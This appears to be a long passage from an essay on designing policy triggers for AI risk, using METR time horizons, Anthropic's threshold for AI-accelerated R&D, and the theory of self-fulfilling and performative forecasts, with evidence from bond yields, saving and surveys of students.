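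| Trigger | Fires if danger is real | Fires if it isn't | Share of alarms that are false | Average cost if loss is 100 | Average cost if loss is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 30% | 86% | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Medium | 75% | 10% | 72% | 1.91 | 4.41 |
| High | 40% | 2% | 49% | 3.20 | 9.20 |

The medium trigger is best for a loss of 100, although nearly three in four of its alarms are false. The low trigger is best for a loss of 300, although an even larger share of its alarms are false. Most alarms from a sensible trigger for a rare and severe danger will turn out to be false, so a ministry should explain this before the first one.

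### Working back from a date

A trigger also has to fire early enough to allow for the lead time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. This lead time matters much more for AI than for dykes because AI capabilities grow by doubling.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that growth. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled people to complete software tasks, record how long each task takes, and then run a model six times on every task. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019,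 and possibly faster since 2024.

The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A working month is 167 hours, so on this trend the horizon reaches it in:

3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) = 9.5 months

That would be around September 2027. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in force by then. The horizon at which it should start is:

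trigger = 167 ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Eighteen months is five doublings, so a trigger that gives that much notice before models reach 167 hours would have to be set at 167 ÷ 32, or 5.2 hours. If the same trend held then, models passed 5.2 hours about eight and a half months before METR's November report.

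If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 167 hours in 18.4 months, and the trigger is 28 hours. A government that started in late November would be just in time.

| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| 18 months | 5.2 hours | 28 hours |
| 30 months | 31 minutes | 8.6 hours |

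The last row allows a year for Congress to pass the law before the 18 months begin. On the faster trend, legislators would have had to start when the best models could handle half-hour tasks. Few would have voted to put evaluators in every leading company on that evidence, so shortening the lead time may be more practical than looking for an earlier signal. A government could hire and train the evaluators now and deploy them once the trigger is met.

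Nobody knows which doubling time will hold. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. When acting late would do much more harm than acting early, it is safer to set the trigger for the faster trend.

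The measurements are also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval covers more than a year of progress at the current pace. The central estimate is just below a trigger of 5.2 hours, but the top of the interval is above it, so a trigger has to specify which of the two counts.

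### What a time horizon leaves out

A model's horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long a person needs to do it, so a horizon of 167 hours would not mean that the model could do a month of somebody's job or work alone for a month. The people METR pays start without background knowledge, like a new employee, and the tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. In the January note, METR adds that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Managers also can't hand over every task below the 50% horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

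Results from real work are lower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the 50% horizon on such work is about 2.5 hours and also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in 22 months instead of 9.5, and a response that takes 18 months could still be ready in time. The choice of tasks can therefore affect the forecast as much as the choice of trend.

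Models do worst on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none of the models met its standard for an employee.

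A time horizon also doesn't show whether a model would use its skills against people, so it would be a poor trigger for announcing that catastrophe had become likely. It is still a reasonable trigger for inspections and better security, which are worth having around any very capable system.

### A complete trigger

A trigger needs more than an indicator and a threshold. The example below is for a ministry that wants evaluators inside AI companies before models can complete tasks that take a person a working month.

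| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | 50% time horizon of each company's best model, including unreleased ones |
| Threshold | Central estimate of 5 hours, or top of the confidence interval above 20 hours |
| Action | Evaluators start work in every leading company |
| Lead time | 18 months, with staff hired in the first six |
| Who checks | An outside evaluator whose findings the company can't veto |
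| If the measure fails | After 90 days without a usable reading, the ministry treats the threshold as crossed |

The last two parts are the easiest to neglect. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and only when it has the capacity. In May 2026 it had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two. A government that relied on this voluntary work could miss a model that crossed its threshold. The rule for a failed measure also affects whether companies help evaluators build better tests. They have a reason to help if a missing reading counts as a crossing, and a reason not to if it counts as an all-clear.

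Sarma and colleagues propose that governments review plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late if AI either completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. A review takes little effort, so governments can tolerate many false alarms, but officials would still have to agree that one of the conditions had been met. The 50% figure is especially open to argument because it depends on how different kinds of research work are weighted. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. If these rates are treated as the automated share of research, the average is 46% when the three kinds of work count equally, but about 55%, enough to meet the condition, when monitoring counts for half and the other two for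 a quarter each.

The RAND researchers also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so an official who checked once a year could find that a model had passed the threshold months earlier.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic set itself a trigger for action and reached it in 2026. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. It applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic's plan is to have made its models harder to steal by that point, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

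Outsiders doubted the company's assessments well before it declared the threshold met. In February, Anthropic published a risk report whose section on automated research relied heavily on internal evidence. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey about the usefulness of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

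Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

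In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its companion assessment, METR said it would not be surprising if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or three times than to two. Ajeya Cotra concluded from that assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz reports. On the day of publication, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It cited its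 expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

Acting on expected progress makes sense when the response takes time. If better security takes a year to build, a company that waits until it observes the doubling will be a year late. The weakness of the clause is that Anthropic decides what it expects, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. The clause could arguably have applied in August, when the private report already called a doubling plausible.

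The threshold rule supports the earlier date. Suppose preparing too soon would mean a loss of 1 for Anthropic but would avoid a loss of 10 if the doubling had arrived. The company should then act once the chance of having crossed the line is above 10%. An estimate just below two with a wide margin of error would put that chance well above 10%, even if the estimate was somewhat too high. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may therefore have been the best single guess but the wrong test for whether to start. How much the delay mattered depends on which protections Anthropic already had. METR's finding that the risk from the July models was low suggests that three months did little harm this time.

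### Rewritten thresholds, failing measures and alarm fatigue

The organisation that wrote a trigger often has to pay for the action, and may have good commercial reasons to reconsider once the condition is met. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

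Some revisions to triggers are justified. Flood planners who use adaptive pathways expect to revise their triggers as they learn how fast the sea is rising, and a company may discover that a test it chose three years earlier measures the wrong thing. A scheduled review, held before anyone knows the next reading, makes it easier to distinguish learning from backing out of a commitment. The company could also be required to publish its reasons and wait six months before loosening a threshold. Laws are harder to rewrite quietly than company policies, although Congress extended surveillance powers that it had promised would expire.

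Measures also tend to fail where people need them most. In spring 2026, time horizons had the same problem as older benchmarks such as MMLU. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's set of about 230 tasks included none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. In May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A ministry with a trigger at 167 hours would have had no way to check it. A trigger at 5 hours was within the test's range, so working back from a long lead time also gives a number that evaluators can measure. The new tasks in November extended the range, but a reading of 27 hours on them may not be equivalent to the same reading on the old ones.

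Anthropic's tests had a similar limit. A thread that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong pointed out that, by the company's account, all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, so it had little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic then had to rely more on staff surveys, the evidence METR trusted least.

Alarm fatigue sets in when people hear so many false alarms that they stop responding, as hospital staff sometimes do with bedside monitors. In the invented example with a loss of 300, the low trigger had the lowest average loss, at 3.15. If officials came to ignore half of its alarms, that average would rise to about 9.1, and a medium trigger that they still obeyed would be better, with an average loss of 4.41.

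AI companies may be creating this problem with thresholds that each new model crosses. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released publicly that met the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. That may be how the thresholds should work, since they are meant to trigger protections and not necessarily to stop a release. Mowshowitz credits the company for openly admitting the result, but doubts that the added monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. People outside the company see only that the model met three thresholds and OpenAI released it.

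Tying different actions to different thresholds reduces alarm fatigue. Officials can start a review that takes a few weeks of staff time when a low threshold is crossed, and send in evaluators or hold back a release when a higher one is crossed. They can then respond to every early alarm, and the stronger responses stay rare enough that people notice them.

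## Forecasts that change what they predict

If a government has promised to act once a danger looks likely enough, a forecast of that danger can help prevent it. Forecasts can also affect outcomes without such a promise, because investors, students and AI companies plan around what they expect AI to do, and their plans can make a forecast more or less likely to come true.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

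The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His best-known example is a solvent bank that fails because customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Other forecasts become false because people act on them. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, and drivers then fill it.

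In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that, under one fairly mild condition, there is always some forecast that will still be correct after people have heard it and reacted.

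Sociologists have studied the same effect in technology. In the 1990s Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough engineers and funders accept that something will be possible, they treat it as a target, and anyone who ignores it risks being left behind. In a 2006 review of this field, the sociology of expectations, Mads Borup and colleagues treated expectations as beliefs about the future that also help attract money and allies and divide up work.

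Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. The US chip industry later used that trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which companies, investors and governments relied on to plan research. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. But the roadmap could only speed up progress that was physically possible. Similarly, a shared belief that AGI will arrive by 2030 can attract funding for data centres, but it can't make today's training methods sufficient for AGI if they aren't.

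### The forecast that stays true

Let q be the probability a forecaster publishes, and let f(q) be the true probability once people have reacted to it. The forecast stays correct only if:

f(q) = q

A value of q that satisfies this is called a fixed point. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point of announced risk leads to enough precautions to remove half a point:

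f(q) = 0.3 − 0.5q

If a forecaster announces a 30% risk, precautions lower it to 15%, half her forecast. To find a forecast that stays accurate once published, she solves q = 0.3 − 0.5q, where q is the announced risk. This gives 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. If she announces 20%, precautions lower the risk by 10 points, from 30% to 20%.

She might not know f, and might instead correct her forecast each time she sees the effect of the last one. Whether that works depends on how strongly people react. In the last column below, the public removes 1.2 points of risk for each point announced, with f(q) = 0.44 − 1.2q. The fixed point is again 20%.

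| Forecast | If people remove 0.5 points per point announced | If people remove 1.2 points per point announced |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 22.5% | 34% |
| Fourth | 18.8% | 3% |
| Fifth | 20.6% | 41% |

With the milder reaction, each error is half the size of the previous one and the forecasts settle at 20%, but with the stronger one the errors grow and the public swings between alarm and complacency. The threshold between these outcomes is a reaction of one point for each point announced. Published dates for AGI also moved back and forth between 2023 and 2026, but the forecasters mostly attributed those shifts to new evidence about AI or changes to their models.

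### Performative prediction

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning and called it performative prediction. They replaced the single number q with a predictive model, and f with a "distribution map" that gives the data people will produce once that model is in use. For example, a video site uses a model to predict which videos each visitor will like and displays them prominently, so visitors watch more of them. The site then retrains the model on what they watched.

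A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged, which is the equivalent of a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that repeated retraining is sure to reach such a point if:

sensitivity of the data to the model < γ ÷ β

Here γ measures how sharply errors increase as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data shifts that setting. For a single probability graded by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity must be below 1, which is the dividing line in the table.

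The basic theory also assumes that the same forecast always gets the same reaction, whatever came before. This is doubtful for AI policy. If an announced forecast of 30% leads Congress to pass a safety law, the law will remain when the next forecast falls to 15%, so the risk may not go back up to 22.5%.

A stable forecast need not have the best score. At the 20% fixed point, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. If she announces 27.5% instead, the risk falls to 16.25% and her expected score improves to about 0.149, even though her forecast is now more than 11 points too high. Her score improves because a rarer event is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Brier scoring therefore doesn't guarantee honest forecasts when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Most individual forecasters have almost no influence, but a widely read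 scenario or an official estimate might have some.

### Forecasts with no right answer, or two

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed f to have no jumps. An unbroken line drawn from the left side of a square to the right must cross the diagonal somewhere, and the crossing is a fixed point. Triggers can create a jump. Suppose the risk is 30% unless the published forecast reaches 20%, at which point a law takes effect and cuts the risk to 5%. Any forecast below 20% is then too low, and any forecast of 20% or more is too high.

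Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. In this example, the forecaster could publish 19.9% three times in five and 20% two times in five. The event would happen 30% of the time after the first forecast and 5% of the time after the second, or 20% on average. This method would make an agency with hundreds of similar questions look accurate, but it would be useless to a minister with one question about AI, because her forecast would be off by 10 or 15 points. She would learn more from the two figures, 30% without the law and 5% with it.

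More than one forecast can also be correct. Suppose a published forecast of at least 50% for AGI by 2035 would lead investors to pay for enough data centres to make the chance 70%, while a lower forecast would leave it at 10%. Forecasts of 10% and 70% would then both be accurate. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes they lead to, but that some of these predictions are as bad as possible by other measures. In the data-centre example, even perfect accuracy wouldn't show whether the forecaster had chosen the better future.

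### What bond prices imply about expectations

Nobody has measured f for AI. Researchers have instead looked for signs that expectations about AI are already changing people's behaviour, and much of the data comes from financial markets.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect transformative AI soon should save less. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is now. If they expect to be dead, it will be worth nothing. With less money saved, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). A simple version of the standard formula is:

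real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + a × expected growth

The factor a measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With a equal to 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. It rises to 6% if people come to expect either growth of 5% or a 3% yearly risk of extinction. A high rate would therefore suggest that investors expected something dramatic, without showing whether they expected it to be good or bad.

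Chow and colleagues support the link between interest rates and growth with data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

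A later test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), examined US government bond yields around each of 30 days on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although by the simple argument impressive models should push yields up. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved earlier.

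In their simplest model, with the parameter *a* set at 2, the average fall corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, which could be extinction or an economy so rich that saving is pointless. But there are other explanations for the fall, and the data can't show which is right.

Good news about AI improves the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and a third economist, uses official budget estimates in which the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending if growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade. Faster growth has the opposite effect, making government debt safer and its yields lower. The economists calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity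 growth would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion, though Congress could spend the windfall on tax cuts.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the pattern harder to interpret. Björkegren studied 47 models, 23 of them open, meaning that anyone can download them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. He also noted that the effects in the first version of their paper added up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024, which is surprisingly large when yields averaged about 4.25%.

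The studies measured the movements in yields directly but used a model to infer what investors believed. Other news may have arrived on the same days, and yields often began moving before the release. The studies are better evidence that bond markets respond to AI news than that investors expect any particular future.

The level of interest rates is no clearer a signal. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not shown up in rates. Robertson (2026) reports in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that by August, real yields in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. High rates fit Chow and colleagues' argument, but Robertson links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies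 and governments. AI companies borrow because they expect AI to be profitable, so their expectations may be raising rates by increasing demand for loans. Higher rates would also make the next data centre more expensive and slow investment a little.

### A race to save

Expecting AI could also lead people to save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI will take over all human work and the income from that work will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives:

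share of AI labour ∝ (household's wealth)^λ

If one household is twice as rich as another, the two get equal shares when λ is 0. The richer one gets two-thirds when λ is 1 and four-fifths when λ is 2. When λ is above 0, each household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbours. If they all do so, nobody's share changes, and everyone has cut their spending without gaining anything. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

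With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Rates rise even though people save more, because lenders give up a chance to own capital when AI arrives and want compensation for that. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a forum post, adds that the extra capital would make people richer later even if transformative AI never came.

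These results come from a model in which every household believes roughly what AI forecasters believe and expects productivity to grow by 30% a year after AI arrives. Maresca says the average household probably doesn't think this way. He also fixes the probabilities of AI's arrival in advance, so the model leaves out the possibility that extra saving speeds up AI research and changes the forecast.

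His next model gives nearly the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Blockworks explains that workers in this model who can't invest in risky assets such as shares save desperately before they lose their wages to AI, and their demand for safe assets pushes the rate down. The two models differ mainly in who can buy a share of the AI economy. Until researchers know more about that, a low interest rate is weak evidence that investors expect AI to arrive late.

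### What workers and students say

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, by Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, reports that about 10% of workers surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in December 2025 feared losing their own job to AI, and 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that worried workers were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their pay, although economists would usually expect them to save more. Among all workers, the share expecting to save less rose from 11% at the end of 2024 to 21% a year later.

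This fits the prediction that people who expect transformative AI will save less, but probably for a different reason. Someone afraid of losing her job probably doesn't expect to be much richer. She may plan to save less because she expects lower pay, or people already struggling with prices may both save less and worry more about AI. The survey also recorded only what workers expected to save, which may differ from what they later saved.

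Students report more definite changes. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that, in an October 2025 survey of 3,801 US college students, 42% of those taking bachelor's degrees and 56% of those taking two-year associate degrees had thought at least a fair amount about changing their subject because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) adds that 16% said they had already changed. Technology students were among the most likely to have considered changing, at 70%, compared with 54% of business students. The students came from an opt-in online panel and judged for themselves whether AI was the reason.

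If forecasts that AI will replace programmers persuade students to avoid programming, the forecasts could become more or less accurate as a result. Employers who can't find junior programmers may automate faster, which would help the forecasts come true. The shortage could also raise programmers' pay, so those who stayed in the field would do better than the forecasts implied. Nobody has yet followed these students long enough to find out which effect is larger.

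| Area | What researchers have measured | What comes from a model or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Yields move around model releases, in different directions for closed and open models | What investors believe about growth or extinction |
| Saving | Workers worried about AI expect to save less | A race to save that raises rates to 10% to 16% |
| Study | 16% of students say they changed subject because of AI | The effect on wages and automation |

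### Racing and precaution

Forecasts that AI will arrive soon could make it arrive sooner by attracting money, and could also make it safer by persuading people to prepare. There is evidence of both reactions. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They would risk bankruptcy if profits did not grow to match, so they are acting on a forecast. Some of that spending is a response to rivals' spending. Maresca's post quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who expects too much building because companies have heard that they need more energy and computing power, and "everybody's going to race."

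Evidence of precaution is harder to quantify. The concerned participants in the 2023 study who became less worried because of growing public attention were already factoring the reaction to other people's warnings into their forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for stronger security is similar because the company can meet it by expecting faster progress as well as by observing it.

If people widely believe a forecast of early AGI, their response can make that forecast more accurate and a forecast of catastrophe less accurate. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it does, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 8%. The forecast of early arrival then attracts enough investment to raise the chance of arrival to 50%. If it also leads to precautions that lower the chance of catastrophe after arrival to 14%, the overall risk falls to 7%, but if they lower it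 only to 18%, the overall risk rises to 9%. The break-even point is 16%, because a one-fifth reduction in the chance of harm offsets a one-quarter increase in the chance of arrival.

No study has measured either reaction, so nobody can say which is stronger overall. The investment is much easier to see, and companies can profit from it directly, while precautions often depend on governments, which take longer to act. This gives some reason to suspect that forecasts of short timelines speed up AI development before they make it safer, but lowering the chance of harm by even a few percentage points would be enough to outweigh the faster development.

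A forecast's effect may depend as much on who hears it as on the date it gives. An investor who hears that AGI may arrive by 2030 might put money into AI companies, while an official might use the same date to plan how quickly to build a testing institute. A forecaster who wants to encourage precautions without more racing among developers can at least publish the risks and available safeguards alongside the date.

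### Publishing a forecast that people will act on

Forecasters can reduce these problems by publishing conditional forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. In the first example, the forecaster could say that the risk is 30% if nobody takes new precautions and 20% with the precautions she expects her forecast to prompt. A minister then knows which precautions the forecaster is assuming, and that the risk would stay at 30% if nobody acted.

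She also needs to describe the expected response precisely enough for people to check it, for example "by the end of 2027, outside evaluators will be working in every leading AI company". Her estimate of f may be wrong. If people remove only 0.2 points of risk for each point announced, a published forecast of 20% leaves a true risk of 26%. If the evaluators hadn't arrived by 2028, she would know to raise the forecast.

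The 30% is a warning and the 20% is a prediction, and people judge them differently. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it. The warning may have been right even if the patient stays well after treatment. A prediction that already allows for treatment should match how often treated patients fall ill.

A forecaster who doesn't distinguish the two may be tempted to exaggerate. With f(q) = 0.3 − 0.5q, announcing 60% would remove the risk entirely. But when nothing happened, the public couldn't tell whether the warning had worked or had been false, and might react less the next time. Suppose each point announced then lowers the risk by only 0.2 points. Announcing 60% again would leave a risk of 18%, only slightly below the 20% that an honest forecast would have achieved if the public still trusted her.

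A forecaster may be tempted to claim every failed prediction as a warning that worked. This is harder if she said in advance how she expected people to respond to the forecast. For example, she might give a 30% chance of catastrophe if nobody takes new precautions. If nobody takes any and no catastrophe follows, she can't credit precautions. The result counts against her forecast, but only weakly, because she gave a 70% chance of no catastrophe.

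Forecasters who name a year also risk being misread. In his essay for Forethought, Ord writes that academics may mean the year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects such complaints in 2027, because *AI 2027* is widely known and many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction instead of an illustrative scenario. The complaints could also hurt the credibility of people who share its authors' concerns but never named that year.

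When a forecast event doesn't happen, how much trust the forecaster loses depends on the probability people think the forecaster gave it. Suppose a listener is equally inclined to trust a forecaster and a critic, and the critic gives AI that matches top experts only a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If the forecaster gave it 27%, as Kokotajlo did, and it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.73 ÷ 0.95, and the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 43%. If the listener had instead read a headline that turned the same 27% forecast into near certainty, say 90%, the ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.95, and trust would fall to about 10%.

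A forecaster who names a year can prepare for this by publishing, just as prominently, the chance that the predicted event won't have happened by the end of it, and what she would conclude if it hadn't. Governments can prepare by not tying a policy's justification to one date. If a minister defends a testing institute by saying that AGI will arrive in 2028, her opponents can try to close it in 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived. The institute would still have a purpose after 2028 if she had instead cited a one in four chance of AGI by then and a growing chance afterwards.

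Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. A conditional forecast like this is good practice if they and their readers agree beforehand on what would count as a slowdown. A treaty that limits training would be easy to recognise as a slowdown. But if a company delays one model by a few months and no such AI arrives in 2027, supporters and critics of the forecast could each claim to have been right.
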